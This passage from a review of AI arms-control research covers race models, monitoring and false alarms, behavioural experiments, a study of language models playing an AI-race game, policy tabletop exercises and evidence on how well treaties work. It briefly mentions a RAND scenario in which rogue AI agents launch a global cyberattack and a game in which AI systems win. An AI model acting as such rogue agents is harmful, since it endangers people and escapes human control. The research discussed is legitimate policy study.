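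The launch of Sputnik in the same month was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and assembled six bombs without setting off a race. These cases match the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, with about one for each combination of gap and secrecy, so they are weak evidence that the model would predict a new case.

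Decisiveness is also hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become surer of what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American forecasts were accurate, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. It had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the urgency. If AI companies can now count on more compute to produce better models, their race is probably fairly decisive, and learning that a rival is level with them could be dangerous.

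Sharing the technology has a different effect from revealing how good it is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every AI lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no prize for arriving first. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so it would bear all of the danger it added instead of only a share. The labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In Gan's illustrative calibration with three labs, a common rule lengthens the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists from 18 months to 69.

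Gan points out that real releases fall short of this because they come late, labs hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read them too. The model also covers only the danger of losing control, so it leaves out criminal misuse of published findings. Still, it suggests that partial openness could be worse than either full openness or secrecy if labs learn how close their rivals are but not what those rivals know.

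### Learning that a rival has stopped

Knowing whether a rival has stopped advancing its models is often more important to a party to an agreement than knowing how good those models are. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that keep advancing their technology until each stops for good. Progress risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

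If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a definite point. At that point, the danger is so great that a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too than extend its lead. Either firm can therefore stop there, confident that the other will follow.

If the news takes time to reach the other firm, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. When the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, though equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

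In the paper's numerical example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes, on average, more than fifteen times as long to arrive as the disaster would. If racing would lead to disaster in a year on average, news would have to take more than fifteen years on average to reach the firms. Slow detection alone therefore looks like a poor explanation for an endless AI race.

Distrust does much more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be unwilling to stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh identify two ways firms might still stop early. Both could stop on the same date without waiting for proof, or one could stop first and hope the other follows when it hears that the first has stopped.

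Faster detection makes it harder to get firms to stop on a common date, but easier for one firm to stop first. With a common date, each firm is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and faster detection adds to the temptation by shortening the wait. When one firm stops first, a reasonable rival will follow sooner if it learns of the stop sooner.

In the same example, suppose a firm puts the odds of its rival being reasonable at 0.09, about an 8 per cent chance, and that racing would bring disaster in a year on average, as before. If news takes more than about 28 months to arrive (a detection rate below 0.43 a year), the firms can sustain a common stopping date. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than about 7 months (a rate above 1.79), stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible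 again.

So an inspectorate that cut the delay from three years to one would have wrecked this agreement, while one that cut it to three months would have saved it. By the paper's formulas, faster detection does this damage only when each firm thinks the chance that its rival would ever stop is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Firms that trust each other more can switch to stopping one after the other before the common date breaks down. Different payoffs would shift this range, and nobody knows where the United States and China would fall. The result is a reason to be wary of modest improvements in monitoring between parties with very little trust, but only a weak reason to avoid monitoring in general.

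### Capabilities that stay inside the company

Stopping for good is an extreme form of restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a constant speed $g$, a fraction of the fastest speed at which capabilities can advance. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's deployed models get ahead of safety research. The firms are "pacing" if they advance together at speed $g$.

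A firm's new models stay hidden for a time $L$ before it deploys them. A firm that secretly races during this period gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival can see anything. If $L$ is six months and safety research moves at half the maximum speed ($g = 1/2$), the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The firm keeps this lead even if the rival then starts racing too.

Whether this temptation defeats pacing depends on how much risk racing adds. If it adds little, firms will not pace however short the monitoring lag, and if it adds a great deal, they can sustain pacing however long the lag. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain pacing only up to a critical lag. If the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes once capabilities are ahead of safety) is constant, and profits and discounting take the values that Fudenberg and Koh use elsewhere in the paper, the critical lag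 is 0.20 units of time at a hazard of 0.7 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Parties that expect a greater danger of disaster can therefore sustain pacing with much slower monitoring.

Racing is also an equilibrium however long or short the lag is, so transparency can make pacing possible but cannot guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting independent evaluators such as METR follow their internal research.

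This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing a rival's capabilities often makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because a pacing agreement limits capability itself, so a company that sees a rival's unreleased models also learns whether the rival is complying. Without a limit, the company learns only how hard it must race to win.

### When the alarm is wrong

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, news may arrive late but is never wrong. Real monitoring also produces false alarms, which are signals of a violation that hasn't happened. These become more common as more parties join an agreement, even if inspectors watch each party as carefully as before.

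Suppose monitoring has a 2 per cent chance each year of producing a false alarm about any given party, independently of the others. With $n$ parties, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.98^n$, which is 4 per cent with two parties, 33 per cent with twenty and 87 per cent with a hundred. If the parties ended the agreement at the first alarm, it would last on average about 25 years with two parties, three years with twenty and little more than one with a hundred, even if every party complied.

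The parties would learn to doubt the alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of parties cheat in a given year, and monitoring catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the parties that comply. Among 10,000 parties, 90 of the 100 cheats would set off an alarm, and so would 198 of the 9,900 that comply. Only 90 of the 288 alarms, or 31 per cent, would be correct.

This percentage depends on how rare cheating is, not on the number of parties, so alarms become less believable when an agreement succeeds in reducing cheating. If 10 per cent of parties cheated, 83 per cent of alarms would be right. The anti-folk theorem describes a separate problem, in which each party's behaviour becomes harder to detect as the number of parties grows. Doubtful alarms also give an excuse to governments that would rather not punish anyone, as Roberts suspected of some American allies.

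A second source of evidence may help or hurt, depending on how inspectors combine it with the first. Suppose satellite images and power records each have the error rates above and their errors are independent.

| When inspectors raise an alarm | Cheats caught | False alarm in a year, 100 parties | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source indicates a violation | 90% | 87% | 31% |
| Either of two sources does | 99% | 98% | 20% |
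| Both sources do | 81% | 4% | 95% |

Requiring both sources makes false alarms about as rare among a hundred parties as they were between two, but twice as many cheats escape. That might be unacceptable for an agreement that a single secret training run could ruin. Inspectors could instead investigate after the first alarm and punish only after the second. Requiring both sources also helps less if they tend to be wrong together. For example, a busy commercial data centre might look suspicious from above and also use a suspicious amount of power.

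### Inspections that give too much away

Letting inspectors see more can reduce errors, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this transparency is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another watches it. An agreement works only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm its rival.

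The amount of monitoring needed depends on the temptation to cheat. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one period, and $\tau$ the chance that the other state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. Success is worth $W$ more to the cheat than the punishment for being caught, and each attempt costs $k$. Let $S$ be the value that the agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and $\delta$ the discount factor. The agreement can deter cheating if

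$$\delta\,[\lambda+(1-\lambda)\tau]\,S\ \ge\ \delta\lambda W-k.$$

The left side is the most the cheat can lose, multiplied by the chance that its rival finds out (a successful effort becomes obvious to everyone). The right side is the cheat's expected gain. For example, with $\delta=0.95$, $S=4$, $W=10$ and $k=0.1$, monitoring must catch at least 14 per cent of attempts if $\lambda$ is 10 per cent. If the cheat can work twice as fast, so that $\lambda$ is 20 per cent, monitoring must catch at least 34 per cent.

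If inspectors learned nothing except whether a state was arming, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Both states could agree to perfect monitoring and save the cost of the arms race. The transparency–security trade-off arises because inspectors also learn other things. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

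Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Refusing inspections therefore does not prove guilt, but Iraq's obstruction kept other states from being reassured that the programmes had stopped, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

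Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in disputes between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s and during the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure includes any spending that would have happened without the trade-off, so it does not measure how much arming the trade-off caused. The cases do show that governments repeatedly worried about the trade-off in very different circumstances.

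The trade-off is likely to be severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst when the restricted activity is small or quick, looks like a civilian one, and takes place alongside other secrets. A forbidden training run can use the same chips as a commercial service, in the same building as a company's trained models and research code. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about military AI. To ease the trade-off, engineers are working on inspection methods that would confirm compliance without exposing the secrets.

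More parties would probably make the trade-off worse, although Coe and Vaynman do not model this. If all members see the inspection reports, how much a state can safely reveal depends on the member best able to exploit the information. A new member can lower that limit but cannot raise it. Deterring cheating still requires at least as much monitoring as before, and more if the newcomer is another rival that a cheat could overtake. A joint inspectorate that kept its raw data from the members would avoid much of the problem, provided it did not leak.

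The model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms, which add a further difficulty. An innocent state that was accused would have to open up further to clear its name, and a rival could accuse it to make it do so.

### Warnings about danger

Knowledge of a danger can spur rivals on, even though it should be the easiest kind to share because rivals who fear the same disaster have a common interest in avoiding it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started a project to help defenders fix them. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". By warning defenders, Anthropic also told competitors that it had built a model capable of finding the vulnerabilities.

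*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models one lab that can publish verified evidence of a danger and one rival that decides whether to speed up. The rival believes the warning, which makes speeding up look riskier. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced labs, so the rival also takes the warning as a sign that it is falling behind. If the second effect is strong enough, some warnings cause the rival to speed up. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, and they withhold their findings more often.

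Paying labs to report makes both effects larger. Over a range of rewards, doubling the reward doubles the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so the rival accelerates four times as often. When a lab's only reward is the protection its warnings bring, Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, because a lab that shares in the danger would not issue a warning that did more harm than good. An outside subsidy removes this safeguard, since the lab may then publish a harmful warning for the money.

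A confidential channel to a smaller group of defenders reduces the chance that each public warning will speed up the rival. Ding's model has only one rival and no treaty, and public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But the result about channels suggests that negotiators of any agreement have to decide who receives a finding as well as what parties disclose, because the same finding can be useful to defenders and dangerous in a competitor's hands.

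The case for sharing is therefore strongest for evidence of compliance that is quick, accurate and reveals little else. Reports on capability are worth having when the agreement limits capability, or when they show that a rival is far behind. They are most likely to do harm between close rivals with no limit in place, which is roughly the position of the leading AI companies today. Governments may want to know more about each other's AI before they agree to a limit, but what they learn before then could make them race harder.

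## Laboratory experiments, simulation exercises and forecasts

Many games in the formal models have two equilibria, one in which everyone holds back and one in which nobody does. The mathematics alone does not determine which one people will reach, so experimenters pay people to play the games and observe what they do.

### Groups of two, four and ten

Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, had University of Pittsburgh undergraduates play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of different sizes. In each round, every player chose to cooperate or defect. Each player got $20 if the whole group cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Whatever the others did, a player who defected got $9 more in that round in the high-cost version of the game and $1 more in the low-cost version. A player who cooperated while someone else defected got $2 in the high-cost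 version and $10 in the low-cost version.

After each round, players learned whether everyone else had cooperated, but not who had defected or how many. The game then had a three-in-four chance of continuing. When it ended, the players joined new groups of strangers and started again, for twenty games in all. The table gives results from the last five games, by which time the players knew the game well.

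| Cost of cooperating | Players | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in later rounds | Later rounds in which everyone else cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| $9 | 4 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| $1 | 4 | 33% | 79% | 41% | 29% |
| $1 | 10 | 69% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

The confidence column comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a player can either defect throughout or cooperate until someone else defects. Cooperating in the first round costs $X$ dollars for certain. If everyone else cooperates too, it also secures an extra $9 a round for the rest of the game, which lasts three more rounds on average, so the prize is $27. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that all the others cooperate is at least $X/27$. With $N$ players who decide independently, the player must therefore believe that each of the others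 will cooperate with a probability of at least

$$\left(\frac{X}{27}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

Larger groups cooperated less at both commitment costs. At the high cost, going from two players to four nearly eliminated cooperation. In later rounds, four players at the low cost did about as well as two players at the high cost, as the formula predicts.

A lower cost of cooperating could not make up for many more players. By the same formula, in a group of ten, cooperating would have to cost about a seventh of a cent for 33 per cent confidence in each player to be enough, because a single defector spoils the result for everyone. More than a third of the players in groups of ten cooperated at first, but in the last five games no player ever saw all nine others cooperate. An agreement that could tolerate a few defectors would need much less confidence in each player.

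In a further test at the high cost, Vespa and colleagues changed the group size after ten games. When groups grew from two to four, first-round cooperation rose slightly, from 53 to 60 per cent, then fell to 17 per cent by the last game. When groups shrank from four to two, it jumped from 18 to 60 per cent at once and stayed there. The delayed fall in the larger groups suggests that early compliance in an enlarged agreement could be misleading. However, the players still changed partners after every game, so the test does not show what happens when two parties with a long record of keeping their promises admit two more.

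### What talking changes

Group size mattered much less once players could talk. Vespa and colleagues took the least cooperative setting, four players at the high cost, and let each group exchange free-form messages before every game in the second half of the session. With chat, cooperation was 99 per cent in the first round and 81 per cent in later rounds, compared with 3.5 per cent and 0.6 per cent without it.

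Group size and payoffs were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Four players had failed to cooperate because none could count on the other three, and a short conversation removed most of that doubt. This is strong evidence that the number of parties is not decisive, at least when it is small, though the experiment did not test chat in groups of ten.

Chat did not sustain cooperation in another version of the game, which had only a 50 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The expected gain from future cooperation was then $9, equal to the cost of cooperating, so cooperating was worthwhile only for a player who was certain that all the others would cooperate. With chat, 30 per cent of players cooperated in the first round but only 4 per cent in later rounds.

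For AI, this suggests that talks could greatly help governments that mainly need assurance about each other. But promises will not dissuade a government that expects a decisive advantage from a secret training run.

Talks between governments would probably work less well than chat between students. The participants earned $18.61 on average, and a broken promise cost a player who had cooperated $18 at most. They had no secrets to protect and no domestic opponents. They also knew one another's payoffs and received error-free information about whether the others had cooperated. The finding that chat helps is therefore probably more reliable than the estimate of how much it helps.

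### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Cooperation can depend as much on information about the danger as on confidence in other parties. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied groups of ten who had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared loss. Groups were very likely to avoid the loss when players knew how much money was needed, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much was needed.

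To see why the location of the threshold matters so much, suppose ten parties each lose 30 if a disaster happens, and each unit of restraint costs its provider 1. If everyone knows that 100 units will prevent the disaster and the other nine parties have provided 90, the last party can avoid losing 30 by spending 10.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 50 and 150, with equal probability, each extra unit contributed in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This saves the contributor an expected 0.3, which is less than the unit costs, but it saves the ten parties an expected 3 between them. They would be better off if everyone contributed more, but each has a reason not to, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

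AI looks much more like the uncertain case. Nobody knows what capability would make an AI system uncontrollable, and the thousandfold range of proposed compute caps reflects this. Negotiators can choose a precise cap, but a party that slightly exceeds it will not expect to cause a disaster. Research that narrowed down where the danger begins could therefore help an agreement more than further evidence of how bad the disaster would be. The experiment also gives another reason to doubt that ten parties are too many, since groups of that size usually succeeded when they knew what they had to do.

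Players in the climate experiment could only lose by crossing the threshold together, whereas a developer might expect enormous profits from being the first to approach a dangerous AI threshold. The result therefore probably applies better to governments that already want a limit than to those still hoping to win the AI race.

### Punishing people on bad evidence

Chat works by building trust, but an enforceable agreement also needs a response when trust fails. *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012) tested what happens when players can punish each other but cannot be sure who deserves it. In each of many rounds, players in groups of three could contribute money to a common fund or keep it, and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some groups the record of contributions was accurate, while in others it sometimes showed that a player had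 contributed nothing when the player had contributed.

When the record was accurate, stronger punishments left players better off, even after the cost of punishing. When the record was noisy, a moderate punishment left them worse off than no punishment. A severe punishment produced more cooperation, but the losses from punishing offset the gains, so players ended up about as well off as with no punishment.

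This result is more worrying for AI than the arithmetic of false alarms alone. The arithmetic shows that innocent parties will be accused, but in the experiment people also kept punishing them often enough to wipe out the benefit of enforcement. Moderate penalties are also the kind governments are most likely to agree to, since few would accept ruinous ones that could be imposed on them by mistake.

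The experiment does not show that an AI agreement would be better without penalties. The players could not call in inspectors, consult a second source of evidence or appeal. One free rider also could not cause a catastrophe, so the players could safely let cheating go unpunished, which the parties to an AI agreement perhaps could not. The experiment does make a fairly strong case for spending money on better evidence before making penalties harsher, and it shows that even three parties can have serious trouble with noisy monitoring.

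### An AI race played by people

None of the experiments above mentioned AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play two technology companies in a race. Each round, every player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and paid 1.4 points more that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

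The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 if the two were level. But a winner risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The risk was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. At a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a company that had chosen Unsafe in half its rounds ran a 30 per cent risk. Losers kept their smaller earnings and faced no setback.

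The rules give the following expected earnings for players who make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe, each gets | Both Unsafe, each gets | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, always playing Unsafe is the better strategy, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, two Safe players do far better than two Unsafe ones. Even then, a player can gain by playing Unsafe once if the rival stays Safe throughout. At the 90 per cent maximum, one Unsafe round out of nine carries a 10 per cent risk but wins the race, which raises the player's expected score from 59 points to 99.

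Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, and the data supported none of them. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60 per cent as at 90 per cent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

Exploratory analysis of the data showed that the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the fullest analysis, players who were level with the rival and had just played Safe had about 80 per cent higher odds of playing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

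Players who understood the rules had a good reason to copy a rival's shortcut, so copying need not be a sign of panic or spite. In a nine-round race, a player who never responds to a rival's one shortcut gets about 9 points, while a player who responds with one shortcut gets back to a tie and can expect about 54, even at the highest level of risk.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was not associated with more caution. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations, because each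 move depends on everything that happened before it.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment could not compare racing with developing alone. There was also no treaty. Players could see each other's moves and risk after every round, and many responded to a rival's shortcut with one of their own. That fits the formal result that information about a rival's conduct can make things worse when the parties have no agreement on what to do with it. A version in which players could first agree on a limit, then either see or not see violations, would test the idea directly.

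### The same race played by AI models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven large language models and compared their choices with the human players'. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

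GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 per cent was close to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave quite differently. A clustering program sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and people produced all eleven. Of GPT-5-nano's games, 95 per cent fell into three patterns, all mostly Safe. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high, responding much more sharply to risk than people did.

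The models were also very easy to steer. Pham and colleagues added to the instructions a sentence describing the company's chief executive as more or less inclined to take risks. In the models they tested this way, replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with how they played. A researcher who used language models to rehearse a negotiation could therefore get nearly any outcome by changing how the instructions described the negotiators.

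It is also unclear how well the models could follow the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. The seven may have done better, but the result shows that a model can recite the rules and make plausible moves without correctly tracking who is winning.

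Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies, with models as the only players.

| Model | Unsafe choices, three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies joined. This is weak evidence that the number of companies does not matter, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. In this version, the companies share a fixed benefit of 4 points in each round, and choosing Safe development takes 1 point from a company. If everyone plays Safe, each company gains a third of a point per round with three companies, gains nothing with four, and loses a fifth of a point with five. Each model also played only ten races at each combination of group size and risk. Pham and colleagues advise against reading the figures as the effect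 of group size, and nobody has yet published results for the same race with larger groups of people.

### Advising a president

Simulation exercises involve people who know how governments work, rather than students, and have them respond to a story rather than simple payoffs. In earlier tabletop games, players acted out a race between the United States, China and AI developers. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has since run a series of exercises in which participants act as senior US officials and recommend a response to a crisis.

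*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first received intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. AGI loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Participants then heard that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted the government's support.

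The participants' disagreements about what to do followed their beliefs about the technology. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold China back. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

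These beliefs correspond closely to the two quantities that determine the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model, the advantage of winning and the harm from losing control. The model gives each state one settled view of both, but participants on the same side in the exercise could not agree on either. This disagreement makes it harder for a foreign government to predict what the United States would accept, or whether the next administration would keep to it.

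Participants also had to judge whether the technical claims were true before they could decide how to respond. Girven, writing about the exercise for RAND's AGI project, lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six runs. Here, verification meant establishing what the Chinese programme and the American company could actually do, which is a different task from checking compliance with a treaty.

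RAND has also run scenarios in which the threat does not come from a rival state. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) includes proposals to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities, improve early warning of biological threats and expand intelligence work. A US–China agreement would address only part of such a problem, since it could not by itself bind everyone able to misuse the technology.

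These exercises are useful for finding out what officials would want to know and where they would disagree. They are much less useful for judging whether an agreement would hold, because participants advised only the American side, and there was no Chinese team to reject an offer, cheat on an agreement or make a better offer. Two Moonshots also opened with a Chinese programme and a twelve-month deadline, which probably made falling behind seem more urgent than it would have in a scenario that opened with an accident.

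In two sessions of another tabletop game, players did try to reach an international agreement. In the first, the US government was assumed to be unusually competent and worried about AI. The US proposed a pause, China accepted, and the human players won easily. In the second, China was assumed to be the competent and worried one, while the US government behaved as the designers expected it to in reality. China could not secure a pause, and the AI systems won.

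One participant attributed this to the two governments' very different alternatives to a deal. The United States had far more compute and could expect to win a race if talks failed, so China had good reason to accept an American offer. China had little to offer in return, and even Brazil was afraid to support its counterproposal. A veteran of the game thought China could have pushed harder, but the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

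In both sessions, the strongest party's attitude and bargaining power mattered more than the number of players. But the organisers had decided in advance which government would be worried and how much compute each side had. Two sessions under those assumptions illustrate well how an agreement might depend on American willingness, but they are very weak evidence of how likely it is.

### How far results can be forecast

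Researchers can at least test formal models and experiments as forecasting tools. Vespa and colleagues used earlier two-player experiments with 996 people to predict how often their own participants would cooperate. For settings that required 33 per cent confidence in each other player, they predicted 37 per cent cooperation in later rounds, and the actual rates were 45 per cent for two players and 41 per cent for four. For settings that required 69 per cent confidence, they predicted 16 per cent. Groups of ten cooperated 18 per cent of the time, but groups of four at the high cost did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

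That is a respectable record for such a simple formula, and it shows that adding players need not make behaviour unpredictable. However, the same method predicted first moves poorly. At 33 per cent confidence, it predicted that half of the players would begin by cooperating, but in groups of four at the low cost, 79 per cent did. Players were more willing to try cooperating than to continue after a failure.

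The AI-race game was harder to predict. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population of players who copy successful strategies. Pham and colleagues report that, in its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. People playing the game behaved almost identically at both risk levels. The model came closer to their behaviour only after Fernández Domingos and Han fitted it to the results by choosing settings with much more random behaviour, so the closer match was not a forecast.

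Forecasters of an AI treaty have even less information. Experimenters set their players' payoffs, but nobody knows those of the American or Chinese government. Forecasters also lack a set of earlier AI treaties from which to calculate a success rate. Experts may have useful knowledge of the people and politics involved, but their answers will depend heavily on how the question defines an agreement. A declaration, a binding treaty without inspections and a treaty with inspectors and penalties could have very different chances of being agreed. An expert could also be right that governments will sign an agreement but wrong about whether they will comply with it.

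Forecasts can also affect what they predict. In the experiment by Vespa and colleagues, a player at the high cost with three partners needed to be 69 per cent confident in each of them. If governments are in a similar position, a widely believed forecast that others will cheat could make them cheat too. The forecast could then prove accurate even if they would have cooperated had they expected others to.

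## The record of past treaties

Nobody can predict how an AI treaty will fare from earlier AI treaties, but governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties on other subjects. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the largest attempt to measure how well treaties work, a review that Hoffman led and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2022. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The meta-analysis used the 82 better studies.

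Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. Studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, found worse human rights practices and more child labour after countries joined. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little would happen if they broke their promises.

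Outside trade and finance, the team compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only treaties with enforcement did better. That transparency made no such difference is a concern for AI, because much of the work on AI agreements aims to reveal who is cheating. The finding fits Iklé's warning that detection doesn't deter cheating unless consequences follow.

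The review also has some evidence that treaties negotiated by more countries tend to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators who need everyone's consent weaken the text to get it. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, included a comparison by number of countries, so the researchers had planned to look for such a pattern. But Poirier and Hoffman call the finding only suggestive. Human rights treaties tend to come from the UN and financial ones from smaller economic organisations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of subject.

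To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted each result to a score called a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Four times as much data typically doubles this score even if the treaty's effect is the same. A low score can therefore mean that researchers have little good data on a kind of treaty, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, which excluded most of the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

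Trade treaties may work because countries can punish violators individually. If one country breaks its promise on tariffs, another can raise tariffs against that country alone and keep trading with the rest. This would be hard to copy in an AI agreement, because a country that suspended its own cap on AI training could not direct that response only at the violator.

### Promises that cost little

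Some compliance scholars are much more optimistic. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others argued that states keep most of their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and that violations usually come from vague wording, weak administrative capacity or unexpected economic change. On this view, a government that falls short needs help more than punishment.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses its rehearsal time and switches to easier pieces. It may make as few mistakes as before, but that would not show that rehearsals are useless. Similarly, a high rate of compliance may only show that governments promised to do what they would have done anyway. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it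 requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. If either breaks the treaty, both return to high tariffs for a time. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of a two-period tariff war can enforce a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of a permanent tariff war cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

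Many arms agreements were shallow by this standard. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each superpower already had or was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

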